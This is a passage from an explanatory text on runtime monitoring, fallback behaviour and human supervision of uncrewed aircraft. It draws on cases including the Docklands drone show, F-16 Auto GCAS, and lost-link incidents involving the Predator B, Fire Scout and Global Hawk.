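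score = (measurement − prediction)² ÷ expected variance of the gap

The variance is the square of the typical gap. With a typical gap of 1 metre, a reading 2 metres from the prediction scores 4. When the sensor and the prediction are both sound and their errors follow a bell curve, the score averages 1. Designers can then use statistical tables to find the threshold for whatever rate of false alarms they will accept.

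| Threshold for one measurement | Share of good readings above it |
|---|---|
| 3.84 | 5% |
| 6.63 | 1% |
| 10.83 | 0.1% |

For several measurements with independent errors, the software adds the scores and uses a higher threshold, such as 7.81 for three measurements at the 5% level. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, it uses the matrix form

score = eᵀS⁻¹e

where e is the list of gaps and S is a table of their variances and of how they vary together. Two gaps of 2 metres in opposite directions then score higher than two in the same direction if the sensors' errors normally go the same way.

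The right threshold depends on what the software does next. At 30 readings a second, a threshold of 3.84 would reject three good readings every two seconds. That is harmless if the software just skips them, but if each rejection aborted the mission, the aircraft could never complete one.

The test can fail if the designers misjudged the typical gap. If they set it at 5 metres to stop false alarms over rough ground, an error of 9 metres scores only 3.24 and passes. The test can also miss an error that builds up slowly, because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction. Suppose a hovering drone's position sensor drifts by 0.1 metres per reading, and the software corrects its estimate by half of each gap. The gap settles at 0.2 metres, which scores 0.04 if the typical gap is 1 metre. After 100 readings the estimate is almost 10 metres off, though every reading has passed the test. Averaging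 the gaps over a longer period would help, since good readings should fall on both sides of the prediction, but the drone may hit something before the average reveals the drift.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Camera images have too many pixels to set a limit for each one, so engineers use detectors that estimate how unusual the whole image is. Many of these detectors reuse the system's image classifier, whose inner layers convert an image into a list of numbers called features. The detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the nearest training images. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images fall within it.

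That threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the detector would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce this to one a day, it could flag only one in 864,000 ordinary images, and it would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

The features the detector uses also come from training. A network trained to separate lawns from driveways and water may have relied mostly on colour, because colour was enough. The green tarpaulin that a classifier would confidently label "lawn" could then have features close to those of real lawns, too.

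Another design trains a second model to estimate how probable an image is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. Such models can assign high probabilities to smooth, simple images whatever they contain. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Jie Ren and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing the model's result with that of another model that had learned mainly about backgrounds. This failure in 2019 models has known remedies, but a more lasting difficulty is that researchers choose the unusual images they test detectors on. A detector that catches nearly all of those images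 may still miss smoke if none of them showed it.

An unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous. A freshly painted red barn may be unlike anything in a delivery drone's training data and still make no difference to its flight. A familiar scene can also be dangerous. Ingenuity had already flown over smooth sand ripples before the flight that destroyed it, so its last landing site would not have counted as new. The number of points it could track on the ground was a better measure of the danger than any novelty score.

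### When most alarms are false

As with the search drone in the desert, most of a monitor's alarms can be false if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one flight in 1,000 leaves the envelope. A monitor catches 90% of those flights and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. Over 100,000 flights, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the envelope (100 flights) | 90 | 10 |
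| Stays inside (99,900 flights) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are genuine, so an operator who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong about 96% of the time. To make half the alarms genuine without missing more departures, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms. If both have the same error rates and their errors are independent, they agree on 81 of the 100 departures and give about 40 joint false alarms, so two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. However, they miss nine more departures than a single monitor would. If a dirty lens causes errors in both monitors, most of the benefit disappears.

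Whether a 4% hit rate is acceptable depends on how dangerous the response is. Suppose a departure destroys the aircraft 70% of the time if nobody responds, but only 10% of the time if the fallback takes over. Responding to the 90 genuine alarms then saves about 54 aircraft. The same response on 1,998 ordinary flights would cancel that gain if it destroyed one aircraft in 37. A brief climb is much safer than that, but an emergency landing in a wood may not be.

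People also adapt to false alarms. The WK006 crew, for example, followed procedure and switched off the ground-proximity abort. This was a reasonable response to a nuisance, but it removed a monitor on a day when the altimeters really were giving dangerous readings.

### The drone show over Docklands

On 14 July 2023 an Australian company launched 500 Damoda Newton drones, each weighing 725 grams, over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands and lost 427 of them in the water. The drones followed timed waypoints about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they could avoid collisions only if each one kept to its planned position and timing. The manufacturer's published wind limit was 8 metres per second.

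The crew knew the limit and had cut back a test the night before because the wind exceeded it. At 18:17, 13 minutes before launch, they measured 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot in command pointed out that nobody had tested the wind at the altitude of the show. The company's wind plan allowed them to send up a single drone to do this, but the crew's checklists did not mention the option, and the ATSB reported that the pilot did not know about it.

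The pilot had little time to think, because the harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and moving the show away from a boat's mast had taken 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. The client and the company's new chief executive were waiting to watch. The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence. When the copilot reached it, the pilot answered "terrified" and then launched.

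| Time | Wind on the screen | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | | The pilot commands the launch |
| About 20 seconds later | 9.9 m/s | 85 drones show errors |
| 18:31:11 | 8.3 m/s | The swarm starts to move over the harbour |
| 18:31:33 | | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| 18:31:48 | | A command to hold position reaches the swarm |
| About 18:31:50 | 18.5 m/s | The wind reaches more than twice the limit |
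| From 18:32:30 | | The ground computer loses almost 400 drones in 20 seconds |

The ground computer had been calculating the wind speed throughout from the drones' tilt, motor speeds and position errors, and it displayed the highest value in the top right corner of the screen. Damoda had added this readout in a software update that year, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there, and it gave no warning when the number passed 8. The move over the harbour started about half a minute after the first clear breach of the limit. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the figure.

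The position monitors worked as designed. Investigators could read the error type for 20 of the 85 drones, and all 20 were T errors, which show that a drone is out of position but not why. The copilot remarked on more than 50 T errors, but the crew did not connect them with the wind. The company had expected some magnetic interference from steel in the old dock, and the instructions treated T errors as information and called for action only if the drone kept moving further from its position.

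Counting the errors across the fleet would have given a stronger warning than reading them one at a time. If each drone had an independent 1% chance of a T error, about five of the 500 would show one, and more than a dozen would be very unlikely. Eighty-five errors at once almost certainly had a common cause. The software could have detected this without any information about wind.

The drones could no longer hold position by the time the pilot ordered them to. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so at 18.5 metres per second it was about 5.3 times as strong as at the wind limit. According to the flight logs, the motors ran at full power and the drones tilted by up to 53 degrees, an angle at which a drone needs thrust of about 1.7 times its weight to maintain altitude. Most of the drones descended slowly into the harbour while still in position-hold mode.

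ATSB found that the lack of an alert increased the risk but did not list it as a contributing factor, because it could not determine whether an alert would have drawn the crew's attention to both the readout and the breach. This finding is cautious, since the software already used pop-up boxes for failed commands, which the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else, and a similar box for wind would have been hard to miss. Damoda added a wind alert in an April 2026 update, with three stages at increasing wind speeds. The update is described in the safety-issue record that ATSB (2025) opened with the report and closed three days after the update.

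Unlike in the Watchkeeper crashes, the condition that caused the Docklands loss was already known. Damoda had published the wind limit, and the software was measuring the wind. But the system did not compare the measured wind with the limit and had no way to make the crew notice the result.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A pop-up works only if a person understands it and acts in time. In runtime assurance, the monitor can change the controls directly. The aircraft carries a main controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a backup simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. When the monitor predicts that the main controller is about to break a limit, it switches to the backup. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

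With this design, engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which may together be a small fraction of the code. They don't have to prove that the main controller always behaves well, so a learned controller could fly the aircraft even though nobody can list everything it might do.

The monitor must act while the backup can still recover, so it has to look ahead. For a diving aircraft that pulls up at constant speed, the height it needs is roughly

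height lost = speed × sin(dive angle) × delay + speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ upward acceleration

The delay is the time the aircraft takes to roll upright before it can pull. For a jet at 200 metres per second, with a delay of one second and a net upward acceleration of four times gravity, the results are:

| Dive angle | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
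| 30 degrees | 100 m | 140 m | 240 m |
| 60 degrees | 170 m | 510 m | 680 m |

The monitor has to use the aircraft's current speed and direction to work out the last moment at which the aircraft can still recover, because a fixed minimum height would work badly. A limit of 240 metres would trigger too late in the steeper dive, and a limit of 680 metres would interrupt ordinary low flying.

The calculation also depends on assumptions about the aircraft. If the aircraft is heavier than the software's figures or its engine has failed, the real pull may be weaker than calculated. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three research workshops, that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context, including the assumptions and kinds of fault it covers. Someone still has to write down that context for a system with runtime assurance, although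 it is smaller and easier to describe.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea with a human pilot in place of the main controller. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it, and the US Air Force began using it in 2014. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

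Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the system's inputs and its response:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation system.
2. It uses data on the aircraft's performance to predict the flight path.
3. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
4. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, waiting until the last moment to do so.

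The pilot can override the automatic collision avoidance system. According to the Air Force Test Center's *F-35 Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology*, the system prompts the pilot before taking over and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. In the U.S. Air Force report, Endsley accepted such takeovers in limited cases, such as when time is very short or people are about to die. She classed automatic recovery to avoid hitting terrain as automation. That classification fits because the system performs one action that its designers fully specified.

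Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The count has risen over the years. An article from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. These figures come from the organisations that developed the system, and counting a save requires judging what would have happened without it. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science reported two such cases over Nevada in 2020, in January and July, and in the first the system engaged at about 2,600 feet (790 metres). A pilot who was awake but distracted might have recovered without help, so some saves may be less certain. AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but this is an estimate, not a measured result.

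Auto GCAS has a strong record even on a sceptical reading of its saves, partly because of the problem it solves. It guards against one hazard, hitting the ground, and engineers can map the ground in advance because it seldom changes. The criterion is also clear, since the system checks whether the predicted path meets the ground and nobody has to decide whether a situation is strange enough to count. Almost every aircraft about to hit the ground benefits from the same manoeuvre, so the software doesn't need to work out whether the pilot fainted, misread an instrument or was looking at a target.

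A single manoeuvre also made testing easier. Test pilots could create the emergency at will by diving at a hillside, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. If every recovery worked, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in the conditions tested, which included mountains and canyons.

False alarms do less harm here than in most monitors, because an unnecessary pull-up normally leaves the aircraft higher than before and the pilot back in control seconds later. They are also rare, because the system waits until the last moment, and an alert pilot has usually turned away by then. The manoeuvre could still be unwelcome beneath another aircraft or in combat.

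Auto GCAS has its own design envelope. It cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its terrain data, and it needs working navigation and flight computers. Taiwan's older F-16s had analogue flight controls, so engineers had to develop a partly digital version before they could install it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. A month earlier, another pilot had lost consciousness and dropped from 20,000 to 6,000 feet (about 6,100 to 1,800 metres) before a wingman's repeated radio calls ended the descent. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because the system relies on the mission computer and could not have helped if that computer had failed. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that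 the United States released new flight-control software for testing in July.

Few uncrewed aircraft have an escape as dependable as an F-16's pull-up. The drones at Docklands could fly back to the launch site on their own, but ordering all 500 back at once would probably have caused collisions. Switching to a simpler controller would not have saved Ingenuity on its last flight either, because hovering, flying on and landing all required the speed estimate it had just lost.

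## What an uncrewed aircraft does when it cannot continue

An automated car that cannot continue can usually pull over and wait for help, but an aeroplane must keep moving through the air for its wings to produce lift. A helicopter can hover, but only until its fuel or battery runs out. An aircraft's fallback behaviour, which is what its designers programmed it to do when it cannot continue its task, must therefore either keep it flying or bring it down. Both may depend on the equipment that has just failed.

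The usual reason an uncrewed aircraft cannot continue is a lost link, a failure of the radio or satellite connection to its operator. Software can detect this with a timer that restarts at every valid message. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes lost links as routine and seldom serious, because most aircraft circle where they are until the connection returns. Designers can choose from six main responses and often use several in sequence.

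| Response | Assumption about the aircraft | Assumption about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The engine and navigation work | The stored route is still clear of high ground and other traffic |
| Loiter in a holding pattern | It has fuel to wait and can navigate around the pattern | The link will return, and other aircraft will keep away |
| Climb to regain contact | The engine has power to spare | Terrain or the horizon is blocking the signal, and the air above is free |
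| Return to base | Fuel and navigation will last the whole way | The route clears the hills, and the base can receive the aircraft |
| Land at once | It can control its descent | The ground below is flat and empty |
| End the flight deliberately | The termination equipment works | A crash here is safer than flying on |

Climbing can help because the curve of the Earth blocks most of the radio signals that these aircraft use. Over smooth ground, an antenna at ground level can reach an aircraft at a distance of roughly

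range in kilometres = 4.1 × √(height in metres)

This gives 41 km for an aircraft at 100 metres and 130 km for one at 1,000 metres. But if the link failed because a computer in the ground station crashed, extra height makes no difference.

Loitering only helps if someone restores the link in time. The U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005) describes an MQ-1 Predator whose crew rebooted both control stations after a computer malfunction in January 2005. They never regained contact, and the aircraft flew until it ran out of fuel.

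### The Predator B near Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a larger aircraft with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. It crashed about 10 nautical miles (19 km) north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but injured nobody. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) sets out the steps that the aircraft normally followed after losing its link:

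1. It turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It skipped this step if it was already above the preset lost-link altitude or within 200 feet of it.
2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading, at the lost-link altitude.
3. After reaching that point and altitude, or after 30 minutes, it flew a stored loop of waypoints until the link returned.

The Predator B could not land without a link, so if nobody restored contact, it would fly the loop until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along it.

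The ground station had two almost identical consoles, and the pilot's froze. He transferred control to the other, where a Border Patrol agent had been operating the camera. On that console, the lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the fuel. It was in the middle position, which had locked the iris but now shut the fuel valve. The checklist told the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, but he had not done so, and the engine stopped at about 03:33.

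The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, but he did not know why and thought the second console had frozen too. About two minutes after the transfer, he and a technician switched off the ground transmitter to force the aircraft into its lost-link routine. They expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and circle while they fixed the consoles.

The second console was working, so by cutting the link the Nogales crew gave up their best way of saving the aircraft. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, concludes from the recorded data that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine from that console if he had quickly recognised the failure. The crew of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had restarted theirs in July 2004, after shutting off the fuel in much the same way. Cutting the link would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen and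 nothing had been wrong with the aircraft.

Radar and telemetry showed that the routine turned the aircraft and began to fly it along the programmed path, but without engine power the aircraft could not climb or hold its altitude. It soon sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, so switching the transmitter back on did not restore contact.

It could not restart the engine either, for two reasons. The software had no authority to reopen the fuel valve, which stayed where the last command had put it. The automatic ignition also worked only while the backup Iridium satellite link was running, and the aircraft had switched that link off to save its battery once the engine stopped driving the generator.

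The same rule switched off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The Predator B left its reserved airspace, between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, and glided down through airspace where other aircraft might have been flying. Controllers cleared the airspace below 15,000 feet around its last known position. They expected it to follow the course it had flown after earlier lost links, but the border agency had changed the lost-link routes without telling them.

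The routine would have gone wrong even with a working engine. The procedure called for a lost-link altitude of 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the mission had entered 9,000. An aircraft patrolling at 15,000 feet would have skipped the climb in step 1 and descended 6,000 feet in step 2. It would then have been 5,000 feet below the reserved block and less likely to regain the link.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor the agency had required for this pilot. The board did not name the lost-link routine as a cause, but it asked for a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link, power for the transponder after an engine failure, and a route to a safe crash site if contact never returned. The contractor who planned the loop and the agency that approved it had checked for populated areas only on a satellite-image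 website, where some pictures were up to three years old.

Even without the engine, a routine that detected the loss of power might have been able to steer the aircraft to a safe crash site in empty desert. About 17 minutes passed between the fuel cut-off and the crash, and in that time an aircraft flying at 100 knots in still air covers about 28 nautical miles (52 km).

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

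Unlike the Predator B, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout had power but did not carry out its routine when operators lost the link on 2 August 2010. The uncrewed helicopter was about 75 minutes into a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), it should have returned to base but veered north-west instead.

AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that the uncrewed helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from Washington when the operators regained control, after about 20 minutes without contact. They restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter to land at nearby Webster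 Field.

Meanwhile, air-defence commanders had to consider what to do if the link stayed down. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) quotes Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who led them, on whether to shoot the helicopter down or let it run out of fuel, "hopefully" over a farmer's field. He said they had not been close to shooting, though F-16s were about to take off to intercept it. Unlike the Predator B's transponder, the helicopter's did report the lost link to air traffic control.

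The Navy blamed a software anomaly and said it had developed a correction, but no detailed official report appears to be public. The Register, drawing on Aviation Week's reporting, gives the fullest explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine. The software cancelled the routine, and the helicopter continued on its course.

This could happen with a hypothetical program that records the link as lost after 10 seconds of silence, then takes a fifth of a second to load the route home. Suppose a late command arrives while the route is loading and cancels the loading. If the program starts the routine only when the link changes from "working" to "lost", it won't start the routine again, because it has already recorded that change. The helicopter then has neither a link nor a route home. A safer program would check several times a second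 whether the link has been silent for 10 seconds and, if so, whether the aircraft is on its way home.

Testers could easily miss this fault. Space War's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) reports that engineers deliberately cut the link to an earlier model, the RQ-8A, at Webster Field in June 2003. The aircraft returned to a chosen spot, landed and shut itself down. A clean cut tests the return flight well but cannot produce a late command. If a failing link delivers one stray command a minute on average, one will arrive during the invented program's fifth of a second in about one of every 300 lost links. A hundred tests with such a link would have a 72% chance of missing the fault.

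The Navy also pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Most of those hours are little evidence of how well the routine that runs only after a lost link works. The number of times that routine had started would be more useful.

If The Register's explanation is right, the fault was a software bug that stayed hidden because the programmers had planned for a link that was either working or gone, but not for one that briefly came back.

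### Ending a flight deliberately

Operators sometimes have to bring down an aircraft that they cannot land safely, and they usually want to choose where. In March 2012, a Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the ship's landing system. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes how the operators tried several approaches, then flew it a safe distance from the ship and brought it down in the sea, where the crew retrieved it that night.

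That decision needed a working link and people with time to think. Other aircraft carry a flight termination system, which can end the flight automatically or on a single command. On the RQ-7B Shadow, a small reconnaissance aircraft, the system stops the engine and opens a parachute. According to the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, it can activate after a catastrophic failure or a lost link, or when the aircraft leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene. It works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, because the parachute needs height to open, and from too high the wind could carry the aircraft far from the intended spot.

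A termination system can fail by ignoring a genuine command or by acting on a false one. The second kind of failure destroyed a Global Hawk on 29 March 1999. The aircraft had taken off from Edwards Air Force Base and was at 41,000 feet over the China Lake range in California. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that it was flying normally when a range unconnected with the flight sent it commands to arm and destroy itself.

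The commands came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a team was testing a termination signal. The journalist Guy Norris wrote that the source was more than 250 km from the aircraft. Air Force investigators concluded that the Global Hawk had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis (AP, 1999). It then carried out the termination sequence correctly. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how it shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert.

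The frequency managers had followed their rules. FlightGlobal reported that each training area had to prevent conflicts only among its own users, and Edwards and Nellis belonged to separate areas. This arrangement works for aircraft that fly low. By the formula for radio range, an aircraft over smooth ground has to be above about 3,700 metres (12,000 feet) to receive a signal from 250 km away, and mountains would raise that height. At 41,000 feet the range is nearly 460 km. The Global Hawk was built to fly high, so its normal flights fell outside the conditions the frequency rules depended on.

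The Air Force changed its flight procedures and stopped using that signal system. A receiver can also reject any command that lacks a code unique to the aircraft. Noise may garble a longer code, so the receiver will sometimes reject a genuine command, but repeating the command makes up for much of this. If each transmission has a 90% chance of arriving intact, independently of the others, three in a row will all fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

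| | Predator B, 2006 | Fire Scout, 2010 | Global Hawk, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The crew cut the link on purpose | The link failed | The aircraft received a termination command |
| Assumption | The engine is running | The link is either working or gone | Any command received is meant for this aircraft |
| What was different | The fuel valve was shut | A late command apparently arrived as the routine was starting | At 41,000 feet it received a test signal from another range |
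| Outcome | It glided down and crashed near a house | It flew on until another ground station regained control | It shut down its engine and crashed |

The Global Hawk had nothing wrong with it, and the Predator B needed only an open fuel valve and a restart. In both cases the fallback did worse than carrying on would have. Designers therefore have to weigh how much harm a fallback can do when somebody triggers it by mistake, from the fuel wasted by an unnecessary return to base to the loss of the aircraft in an unnecessary termination.

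### Contingency planning in 2025 and 2026

Regulators now expect operators to plan for a lost link before they fly. In the United States, public agencies that apply to the Federal Aviation Administration for a certificate to fly larger drones must describe their lost-link procedures. European Union product rules from 2019, still in force in 2025, require many small drones to have a "reliable and predictable" way to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people.

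For riskier flights, European authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, whose version 2.5 the EU's aviation safety agency adopted in 2025. The operator draws three zones, one inside another:

- The flight geography is the space in which the drone should stay during a normal flight.
- The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that strays into this volume must follow a planned contingency procedure, such as returning home or landing at an alternative site.
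- The ground risk buffer lies outside both. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the operator ends the flight, and the buffer has to be wide enough to contain the crash.

A simple starting point is to make the buffer at least as wide as the drone is high, so a drone flying at 120 metres needs a buffer of at least 120 metres. This method addresses the weakness that the NTSB found at Nogales, where nobody had planned a safe place to crash. It also limits the damage from causes that nobody foresaw, because the operator ends the flight based on the drone's position, regardless of how it got there. But the drone or its operator must still know that position, and the termination command must still reach the drone.

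Air traffic controllers can now recognise a lost link from a dedicated transponder code, 7400. On 9 April 2026 a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, crashed after an emergency over the Persian Gulf. World War Wings' *U.S. Navy Confirms Loss of MQ-4C Triton Over Persian Gulf* (2026) reports that the aircraft signalled a lost link and then a general emergency. It descended from above 50,000 feet to below 10,000 in less than 15 minutes. US Central Command declined to comment, according to TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026), and the cause does not appear to be public. The order of the signals does not show that the lost link was the first failure or that it caused the crash, since at Nogales the engine had stopped before the link failed.

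### What jamming changes

In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed proven capabilities that the US military used too little, including automatic return to base after a lost link. It also warned that most experience with uncrewed aircraft came from places where the enemy posed little threat, and named jamming as a vulnerability. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies an aircraft uses, so that the aircraft's receiver cannot pick out the real signal.

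This has become routine in the war in Ukraine. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. By 2025 both sides were controlling many small attack drones through spools of optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. But the fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range.

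Jamming undermines loitering first. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, their relative strength at the aircraft is

operator's signal ÷ jammer's signal = (distance to jammer ÷ distance to operator)²

Suppose the jammer and the operator transmit at equal power from 12 km apart, and the drone is directly between them, 10 km from the operator. The jammer's signal at the drone is then 25 times as strong as the operator's, and circling there will not change that. If the drone flies 5 km back along its route, the operator's signal becomes about twice as strong as the jammer's, and the link may return. Climbing could increase the interference by lifting the drone above a hill that had shielded it from the jammer.

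Turning back requires navigation, which jamming can also disrupt. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak at the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. A drone that flies home for 20 minutes using only its compass and airspeed, in an unknown crosswind of 5 metres per second, will miss by 6 km. A camera that recognises landmarks can correct the error, but it needs visible texture on the ground, as Ingenuity also did when flying over sand.

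An enemy can also broadcast false satellite signals, a technique called spoofing, to shift the aircraft's estimated position. If the false position moves slowly, each reading may pass a prediction-error test, and an aircraft trying to return to base can then fly to a place the enemy has chosen.

In peacetime, designers could treat the loss of the control link and the loss of satellite navigation as separate, rare faults and use one system to cover for the other. A jammer can cause both at once for every aircraft in the area. If fifty drones then return to the same strip, they may collide or run out of room to land. An enemy who jams a drone can also learn where its operators are by watching which way it turns for home.

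### One response or several

Engineers can test a single fixed response often, and crews can remember it. Controllers can clear the right airspace if they know where an aircraft will go. The border agency's certificate for the Predator B therefore required an automatic recovery procedure to make the aircraft predictable after a lost link. Simple code is also easier to check, which is why runtime assurance relies on a simple backup. If the response depended on five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the engine was running, engineers would have up to 32 cases to test.

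The case for selecting a response is that no single one suits every fault. The Predator B's routine began with a climb or a flight to a waypoint whether or not the engine was running. But selection adds a new way to fail, because the software may misjudge the situation and choose badly. Call the success rate of the fixed response b, that of a correctly chosen response s, and that of a wrongly chosen one w. Selection does better only if

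share of wrong choices < (s − b) ÷ (s − w)

In an invented example, the fixed response works 95% of the time, a correct choice 99% and a wrong choice 50%. Selection then does better than the fixed response only if the software chooses wrongly less than about 8% of the time. The software has little to gain from choosing when the fixed response already works almost everywhere. If jamming cuts the fixed response's success rate to 60%, selection does better even with nearly 80% of the choices wrong, provided that the success rates for correct and wrong choices stay the same.

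For civil flights in shared airspace, the best compromise is probably a short published list of responses, each triggered by something the aircraft can measure directly. If its propeller speed were near zero, the aircraft would glide to the nearest surveyed clear area. If its engine worked and its navigation were reliable, it would fly a route that controllers already had. Controllers could still predict what it would do if the transponder kept working. Military aircraft under attack have more reason to vary their response, since an enemy can exploit a predictable one.

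Such a list also needs current data. The border agency's ground computer held three lost-link routes for different parts of the border, and the pilot could change any of them in flight. On the night of the accident, the aircraft's lost-link altitude was still set to 9,000 feet when its engine stopped.

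## Why a human supervisor often cannot take over in time

When software runs out of suitable responses, the usual remedy is a person who steps in. This works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

On 1 June 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze while it was over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the fault was not serious in itself and the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, but then misread what the aircraft was doing, put it into a stall and never recovered. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes the pilots' confusion partly to poor displays and to automation whose workings they could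 not see.

Those pilots noticed the problem almost at once and had their hands on the controls, but they did not understand it in time. The supervisor of an uncrewed aircraft also has to work from a screen, without feeling the aircraft move.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but Bainbridge pointed out that the designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In a brittle system, these include handling every situation for which nobody could write a rule.

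The operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator also cannot verify each of the computer's decisions as it happens if the company installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person.

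Taking over requires up-to-date knowledge of the process and skills that fade without use. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor responding to an alarm has no such preparation.

Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper draws on industry experience and earlier research, not an experiment, to explain why takeover should be difficult. It does not measure how much harder automation makes it.

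### How supervisors fall out of the loop

A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer follow the automation closely enough to take over quickly. In the U.S. Air Force report, Endsley gave three causes:

- The interface leaves out information the person needs and often gives little feedback about the state of the system.
- The job requires long periods of monitoring, and attention can decline after as little as 30 minutes.
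- The person changes from processing information actively to receiving it passively.

Better displays address the first cause, and shorter shifts may help with the second. The third is harder to remove because it can affect someone who is paying attention. A passenger who looks out of the window for a whole journey may still be unable to drive the route the next day, while the driver, who had to choose each turn, probably could.

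Endsley added that even highly trained pilots do not fully understand every mode of their flight computers. Similarly, the Watchkeeper crew overrode automatic aborts whose purpose nobody had explained to them. Automation can also distribute work badly by reducing it during a quiet cruise and adding to it during take-off and landing.

Endsley later called the general difficulty the automation conundrum, an idea from a paper she published in 2017. She wrote in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018) that adding automation and making it more reliable makes its supervisors less likely to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

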